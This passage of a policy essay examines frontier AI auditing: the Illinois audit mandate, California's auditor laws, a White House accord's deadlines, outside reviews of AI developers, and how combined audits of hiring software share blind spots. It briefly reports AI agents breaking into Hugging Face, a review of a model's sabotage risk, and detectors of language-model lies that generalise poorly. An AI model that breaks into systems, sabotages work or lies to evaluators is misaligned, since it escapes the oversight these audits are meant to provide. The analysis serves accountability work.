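The NYU Stern article treats this limit partly as an advantage. It argues that because experts don't agree on safety benchmarks, checking whether a company kept its promises is more practical than judging whether its safeguards are good enough. This is a fair defence of Illinois's starting point, since a company that breaks its own safety rules is worrying whatever one thinks of the rules, and until now outsiders have mostly had to take its word that it follows them. But a favourable report will give no assurance that the safeguards are adequate, and the article itself calls for other states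 to set substantive standards for frameworks.

### Auditing standards for a field that has few

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first phrase for their rules on auditing financial statements, which cover planning, independence, evidence and reporting. Many of these rules would also work for AI audits, but they don't cover how to test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. AI has few settled auditing standards of its own. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

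Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. New York legislators had already dropped a similar requirement from their frontier AI law after months of negotiation.

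Supporters reply that auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal duty will create demand for the missing expertise. This is convincing for checks that an experienced auditor can already make, such as whether a safety review took place before a release, who signed it, and whether that person could have refused. It is less convincing for judging whether the review was any good. Demand alone may not produce a sound method. Large firms carried out the EU's platform audits under a legal standard of assurance, but critics found that the first auditors assessed AI systems inconsistently.

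The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the Illinois agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Such guidance would cost the agency little and could settle several open questions. For example, the agency could ask auditors to state the level of assurance for each conclusion and to test the company's most dangerous capabilities directly.

Evaluators have also started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the conditions don't cover recent employment at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers. The conditions require an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but don't expressly stop a competitor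 from controlling it. Donors to an evaluator may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the resulting evaluations captured. Gaps in a conflict-of-interest policy make it harder for a reader to rule out that an evaluator has softened a finding, though they don't establish that any has. The most difficult problem on Bak-Coleman's list is future access. An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation to see its next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one, even if it takes no money and employs nobody with a connection to the company. The Illinois Act's ban on financial interests wouldn't address this either. A rule that someone other than the developer chooses the auditor probably would, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests.

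### Who may audit in California, and what Congress might do

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on third-party AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

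Illinois requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, while California's laws mainly cover who the auditors are and how they should behave. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for voluntary certification, which a developer could have used in its defence if sued over an injury. Such an incentive can lead developers to seek certification without the state requiring it. It also makes lenient assessments more harmful, because an undeserved certificate could weaken an injured person's case as well as mislead customers.

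The two approaches could work together. A developer looking for an auditor to meet its Illinois duty might choose one from the California registry, and the Illinois Attorney General might ask why a developer hadn't done so. But a registry entry is evidence about an auditor in general, not about whether the auditor had enough access or time to support a particular conclusion.

The main federal proposal for licensed auditors is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by two members from different parties. As DLA Piper summarises it, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire them for audits. The proposal would combine a duty to be audited, like Illinois's, with a stricter test of who may audit. A licence that the government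 can withdraw also gives an auditor something to lose. However, developers would still hire their own auditors and could choose the most lenient licensed firm.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to provide accreditation and funding, because safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors that the companies select. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes other proposals, which would give the testing to a single independent organisation, require government approval before AI systems are released, or place outsiders permanently inside the companies. Permanent inspectors would see far more of how a company uses its AI systems internally than an annual visitor would, but they might also come to share the company's point of view.

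If Congress passes a law, it could replace parts of the Illinois one. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated, but only if that law's audit and incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. Congress could also override state laws altogether.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. In Mascellino's account, the accord has four layers:

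1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

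This structure resembles how internal auditors already divide responsibility between managers, checkers and the board. It is sensible for a company whose risks begin during training. Asking whether controls "are working" is also more demanding than asking whether they exist. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

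The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists for all six companies:

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
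| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired someone, but finding out whether its controls work will take much longer. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding, and Stan notes that the audits have no completion date. If a company's minimum standards take effect on 31 January 2027 and the auditor wants six months of records to test whether staff follow them, the auditor couldn't report on operating effectiveness before August. A report in February could describe only the design of the controls.

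Another problem is that the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so a company may well ask its auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be judging its own work, a conflict that Desai warns about. The accord doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't define independence, conflicts of interest or the qualifications an auditor needs. Companies also have less than a month after the December meeting to choose an auditor, which favours firms that already work for them.

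The accord also doesn't set a level of assurance. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, which has the authority to act on them but also has a duty to the company. The vendor that rents the model might never learn what the auditor found, and the applicants whom the vendor's software scores are even less likely to.

### What outside reviewers have done so far

Outsiders reviewed parts of frontier developers' work in 2025 and 2026, with the companies' agreement. In January 2025, Desai's firm Schellman certified Anthropic's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. That October, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face followed in 2026.

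| Review | Scope | Access | Type of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schellman on Anthropic | The company's AI management system | What a certification audit requires, such as procedures and records | Certificate that the system conforms to the standard |
| METR on GPT-5 | Three ways in which one model might cause a catastrophe | The model, some of its reasoning and background information from OpenAI | Opinion that a catastrophe by these routes was unlikely |
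| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report | The company's written case that the risk from its models was very low | The report and contact with the company | Agreement with the overall conclusion, and criticism of some of the reasoning |
| The Hugging Face inquiry | One incident | Six days at OpenAI's offices, but no queries to the main model involved | Findings on seven questions agreed in advance |

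These reviews can't be ranked on a single scale. The certificate has the broadest scope but gives the least information about any one model. METR's GPT-5 report is the most useful for judging whether that model was dangerous, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it before publication, and readers can't check whether they changed anything important. The sabotage review is closest to an accountant's attestation engagement, because Anthropic made the claim and METR judged it. None of the four includes an opinion on whether a whole company had followed its safety framework for a year, which is roughly what Illinois will ask for in 2028.

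The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes some outside assessments in which assessors test a model with a different method to see whether the developer's safety conclusions hold up. In others, the assessors only supply specialist knowledge or extra staff during a busy period of testing. Both kinds can make a model safer, but only the first is much of a check on the developer. A company that advertises "ten third-party assessments" should say how many of them tested its safety conclusions.

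More access alone won't fix this, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. If the most important failure in the Hugging Face incident lay outside the agreed questions, another week at OpenAI's offices might not have helped. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. A review agreed in advance is more informative if the reviewers can follow an unexpected finding and publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

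### Whom the audits would protect

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, warns that badly designed outside assessments could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The new arrangements address the first problem fairly well. Illinois requires frameworks to cover internal use and the theft of model weights, and the accord covers training as well as deployment. Both would lead an auditor to examine the kind of testing incident that several developers disclosed in 2026. The weakness is that the company still chooses most of the thresholds and safeguards.

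These audits do much worse on everyday harms. If a fault in a frontier model led hiring software to reject thousands of capable women, it wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under the Illinois Act, because nobody would have died and no property would have been damaged. Legislators had reasons to keep the Act narrow, and discrimination law covers some of the gap. But a favourable Illinois audit of a model supplier isn't evidence about whether a vendor's hiring scores are fair.

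Whether the audits protect companies more than people will depend on what happens to bad results. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's hiring law as an audit rule that seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Frontier developers could publish a favourable summary and redact the awkward details. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A clean report may therefore reflect a weak test as easily as a safe model. Reports would be more useful to the public if the Attorney General could read them in full and auditors had to list the risks that nobody had managed to test.

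## When the three kinds of audit disagree

A frontier developer could pass its annual audit in Illinois while a hiring tool built on its model fails a bias test, and both reports could be correct. The same can happen inside one company. If the retailer's board commissions governance-led, process-led and technical audits of its applicant-scoring software and the reports seem to conflict, the board should check whether the auditors examined the same version, over the same period, against the same criteria before deciding which report to believe. Often they didn't, and the conflict disappears once the board limits each conclusion to what its auditor examined.

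Sometimes the findings do contradict each other. If the vendor's test file gives an impact ratio of 0.95 and an auditor calculates 0.70 from the same applications, somebody has made a mistake, and the auditor should find it before reporting a conclusion.

### Four sets of reports

| Situation | Governance-led audit | Process-led audit | Technical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound governance but biased output | The head of human resources approves every change, and the risk committee discusses every bias report | Staff completed every planned check | The impact ratio for women is 0.70 |
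| Good test results but no way to stop the software | Nobody can suspend it in practice | The vendor tests every update | The ratio is 0.96, and error rates are similar for men and women |
| Complete records for a version since replaced | The head of human resources approved version 4 | The file for version 4 is complete | Version 4 met its limits, but nobody has tested version 5, which is now live |
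| A sound vendor model that the retailer misuses | The vendor has clear rules, but nobody at the retailer approved the new use | The vendor's file is complete, but the retailer skipped its own checks | The scores work well for shop jobs and badly for warehouse jobs |

Suppose the ratio of 0.70 comes from 4,000 men, of whom the software selected 1,200, and 4,000 women, of whom it selected 840. The 95% interval is about 0.65 to 0.76, which is strong evidence that the software breaches the retailer's limit of 0.80. Good governance doesn't offset that result, but it does make someone more likely to act on it. The auditor should next find out why the committee's own bias reports didn't lead anyone to fix the gap. The analyst who writes them may have pooled all jobs. If the reports did show the gap and the committee accepted it, then the governance-led auditor was wrong to think that oversight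 was working. The technical auditor should also check whether the software misses more qualified women than qualified men, which the ratio doesn't measure.

When the software tests well but nobody can stop it, the board can conclude that the scores currently meet its limits, but not that the retailer has the software under control. How much this matters depends on how long a fault would last. At 20,000 rejections a year, software that took 90 days to replace would reject about 4,900 people after a fault was discovered. If the retailer could switch it off within a day, it would reject about 55. The obvious next check is a drill in which the head of human resources suspends the software for an afternoon, without warning, to see whether recruiters can manage without it.

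The favourable reports on version 4 give the board almost no assurance about version 5. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of problem "configuration drift", one of several "abstraction errors" in which an auditor assesses the thing examined correctly but misjudges the risk that matters. They point out that a system's behaviour can change when somebody alters its instructions, its filters or the data it can look up, even if the underlying model stays the same. Comparing model names is therefore not enough. The auditor should get the log of live versions, run the same few hundred applications through versions 4 and 5, and ask how version 5 went live without a file of its own. If the vendor no longer has version 4, the auditor must test version 5 from scratch.

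In the misuse case, the vendor designed the scores to help recruiters decide which applications for shop jobs to read first. The retailer now uses them to reject everyone below a cut-off, including applicants for warehouse jobs. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can make an unsafe whole. The vendor's favourable audits remain correct for the use it described, but the evidence doesn't support the retailer's use. The next step is to check what the vendor's instructions and contract allowed, and what its salespeople said. If they recommended the cut-off, the vendor shares responsibility, and its process-led auditor missed something important.

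### Kinds of audit or kinds of evidence?

Real audits do not fit neatly into the table's categories. SMACTR, the process-led framework by Raji and colleagues, includes a testing stage, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing an organisation, requires impact assessments of individual AI systems.

Technical auditors rely on records too. They need a version log to know which version of the system they tested, and a record of who applied to tell whether their sample is complete. Verma and colleagues list documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions for any independent evaluation. They also report that developers often treat documentation as optional because they work quickly and on several projects at once.

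The three families are therefore more accurately described as kinds of evidence than as kinds of audit. Criteria and a conclusion make something an audit, and many useful conclusions need more than one kind of evidence. For example, to check the claim that a recruiter properly reviews every rejection, an auditor needs the policy to know what "properly" means, the log to see whether the reviews happened, and a few planted errors to see whether recruiters notice them.

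The labels are still useful for planning the work. Mökander and colleagues note that governance audits require an understanding of companies and an ability to deal with people, that model audits require technical skill, and that one organisation may not have both. But the label doesn't determine who should do the work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats what an auditor examines and who the auditor is as separate questions. The retailer's own staff can calculate an impact ratio, and an outside firm can read the retailer's minutes. A reader who wants to rely on a conclusion needs to know which evidence supports it, whichever label the report uses.

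### How findings should travel

Mökander and colleagues designed their three layers (governance, model and application audits) so that the output of one becomes an input to the others. The hiring software shows how this could work. A model auditor finds that the language model the vendor rents often misreads foreign job titles, and records this as a known limitation. The application auditor then tests the hiring software on people who have worked abroad and finds that it rejects too many of them. The logs go back to the model's provider, which can retrain the model and correct its published description. The governance auditor checks whether the provider has a working procedure for receiving such feedback.

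This exchange matters because the auditors have unequal access. In the scheme, the governance auditor has the most, including access to staff, internal documents and training data, while the application auditor often needs only inputs, outputs and public information. The auditor closest to the applicants therefore knows least about the model. Mökander and colleagues expect the full governance report to go to the provider's management, with selected evidence going to regulators and to companies that build on the model. If the provider selects that evidence, it may leave out an embarrassing limitation.

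The scheme also leaves a gap for the retailer, because it has no governance audits for companies that build on a model. There are so many of these companies that auditing them would be hard. The scheme relies instead on the application audit to check whether a product's purpose fits the model's intended use. That check could catch the warehouse cut-off, but only if the auditor looks at how the retailer uses the scores as well as at the vendor's product. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory but use application audits more selectively, so this retailer might never have an application audit.

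The governance layer may be the weakest in practice. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) finds that current audits of language-model systems focus on model capabilities and on applications in particular fields. Without an audit of the provider's organisation, nobody checks whether it reads the logs that application auditors send back. A simple remedy would be to attach a version, a date and a named recipient to every finding, and to require the recipient to reply.

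### What each level costs and misses

The December 2025 proposal for internal audit at frontier AI companies divides the work differently. Gomez and colleagues compare three levels of audit within one company:

| Level | What the auditor examines | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases | A blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards such as refusals | Fast | High | High | Theft of the model |
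| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Oversight, decision rights and escalation | Slowly | Low | Low | Whether the technical controls work |

These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, but they are useful for deciding how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits for governance and for stable system controls. They would examine models and fast-changing controls more often when an incident or a jump in capability justifies it. For a sudden problem outside the audit plan, they suggest a review that gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

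Mökander and colleagues' layers follow the supply chain from the developer to the finished product, whereas all of Gomez and colleagues' levels belong to one company. Their "system" level has no direct equivalent in the older scheme. An audit at that level would suit the vendor, which needs to know whether its monitoring would catch a bad update, but it wouldn't reveal that a customer is using the scores for the wrong jobs.

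Gomez and colleagues also rate a combination of all three levels. They expect it to cost the most in total but to cause only moderate friction, because the company can spread the work out. They expect its findings to go out of date slowly, since controls at one level can detect or make up for a failure at another. This seems right for some failures. For example, good monitoring might catch a new kind of attack that the model's tests didn't cover. But it is too optimistic about version 5 of the hiring software, because a sound committee structure can't renew an expired bias test.

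### Three audits of one log

The blind spots in the table are the basis of the argument for combining audits:

1. Each kind of audit misses some failures.
2. Another kind can find many of them.
3. Therefore, several kinds together give more assurance than one.

The four cases support this, since in each one at least one auditor found something that another would have missed. Combining the audits adds more assurance when the auditors miss things for different reasons.

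Suppose all three auditors use the same export of past applications from the vendor. The governance-led auditor uses it to trace decisions, the process-led auditor to sample cases, and the technical auditor to calculate selection rates. If each audit has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, and the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the export hides the fault, perhaps because it leaves out every application that the software couldn't read. In that event all three auditors miss it. When the export is complete, each auditor misses the fault one time in nine, so that each audit still has the same overall chance of missing it:

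0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20.

The chance that all three miss it is now

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101.

The chance that all three audits miss the fault is then 10.1%, more than twelve times what it would be if they were independent, although no single audit is any worse. A fourth audit of the same export would only reduce it to about 10.0%. Even a crude check would help much more if it used separate data. For example, if an auditor asked applicants to forward their confirmation emails, and this check missed the fault half the time, the chance of missing it altogether would fall to about 5.1%.

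*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases, provided they fail independently. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes how safety engineers correct for shared causes with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In the example of the vendor's export, the beta factor is 50% because half of each audit's misses come from the export.

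Hiring different people doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure. Shared failures could become a problem for auditors who use AI models to read records or grade answers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

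Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence that depend on different materials or theories may still not be statistically independent, in which case their agreement can support a conclusion less than it seems to. In the hiring case, the approvals, the development file and the error rates might all rest on the same definition of a good hire as somebody who stayed for two years. All three auditors could then overlook the harm to people with long-term illnesses, even if no record was false or missing.

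### How much a second argument adds

The safety case for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had one argument from the quality of the design process and another from direct examination of the finished software. This is close to combining a process-led audit with a technical one. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works out how much confidence a second argument can add.

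In one of their examples, each argument has a 10% chance of depending on a false assumption. Even when its assumptions are true, the evidence leaves a 10% doubt about the claim. They cautiously treat the claim as false if every argument has a false assumption, and give no extra credit for having two sound arguments instead of one. Confidence in the claim is then

0.9 × (1 − *r*),

where *r* is the chance that no argument has true assumptions. With one argument, *r* is 10% and confidence is 81%. A second argument raises confidence to 89.1% if both sets of assumptions are false only 1% of the time, which is what independence would give. If they are both false 5% of the time, confidence reaches only 85.5%. If they are always false together, it stays at 81%, and the second argument has added nothing.

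Bloomfield and Littlewood concede that putting real numbers into such formulas is very hard. It is also hard for the hiring software audits, since nobody knows how often a vendor's export hides a fault. But the formula does show that an auditor who doubts the export should look for another source before hiring another team to analyse the same one.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a system with one argument from testing and another from a formal check of the software. In a fairly plausible example, the extra argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other examples, an entirely favourable second argument *lowered* overall confidence. They take no position on whether the drop in confidence happens with real experts and real systems, but it isn't absurd. If a reviewer of the hiring software agreed with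 all 3,000 of its scores, one might suspect that the reviewer had seen the scores beforehand, and trust the reviewer's earlier work less.

### When to leave an audit out

The money spent on combining audits might do more good elsewhere. Littlewood and Wright ask whether it is better to divide a fixed budget between two kinds of argument or spend it all on a larger test. For a small retailer that wants to know whether its impact ratio is below 0.80, the larger test may well be better. Dividing the budget in three could leave the technical auditor with too few applications to reach any conclusion, while the other two auditors describe committees and files that were not in question.

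A combined report also delays the technical findings. If the vendor updates its software every six weeks and the report takes four months, at least two new versions will have appeared before the board reads about the version that was tested. The technical auditor should report as soon as the tests are finished, even if the interviews continue.

Using three firms can also leave responsibility unclear, since each may assume that another has checked whether the export is complete. Gomez and colleagues see a similar danger when a company mixes internal auditors with outside specialists, because people may not know who owns a finding and who has to follow it up. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for their work. That helps as long as the lead auditor doesn't merge the results into one grade, because an overall rating of "good" could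 be the average of excellent governance and an impact ratio of 0.70.

### Choosing by decision, severity and access

A better way to choose is to start from the decision somebody has to make. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish the confidence a decision requires from the confidence the argument provides. An auditor can do the same without their mathematics by writing down the decision, the claim it depends on, and what would happen if that claim were false.

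| Decision | Evidence to get first | What to add if a mistake would be serious |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to install an update | Scores from the old and new versions on the same applications | A rehearsal of going back to the old version |
| Whether to renew the vendor's contract | Selection and error rates for the retailer's own applicants | The vendor's records of how it tests and corrects its software |
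| Whether to use the scores for a new kind of job | The vendor's stated purpose, and a trial in which recruiters read every application | Approval from somebody who can stop the new use |
| Whether the board can rely on management's control of AI | The register of systems, and decisions traced through the logs | Direct tests of the systems that could do the most harm |

Severity depends on how many people a mistake would affect, how badly, and whether anyone could correct it. If the software puts applications in a poor order but recruiters read them all the same day, the harm is small and a quick technical check may be enough. If it rejects people who never learn why, most of them can't complain, so the retailer needs stronger evidence before using the software. Brundage and colleagues also suggest aiming for more assurance when a company has strong incentives to cut corners.

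Limited access restricts what an auditor can conclude, though more queries can sometimes make up for shallower access. When Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors, deeper access to the audited model reduced the error in estimating a gap between two groups by only 0.01 to 0.03. With larger auditors, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. A retailer that can't see inside the vendor's model should therefore ask for more scored applications before it presses for access to the model's internals.

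Access mattered more for detecting lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues scored their detectors on a scale where 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to a model's internals scored 0.90 on average. Detectors with access to one internal layer averaged 0.92 when trained on 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. But when detectors with full access were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, their average score across the models fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An auditor who gets this access should test the detector on several kinds of lies before relying on it.

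If the auditor can't get the evidence a decision needs, narrowing the claim is better than adding an easier audit. Without the vendor's version log, the auditor could report on the scores collected this month and draw no conclusion about last year. The retailer can prevent some of these gaps in evidence by saving its own copy of every application, score and version number from the day it installs the software. The next auditor would then have a source the vendor doesn't control.
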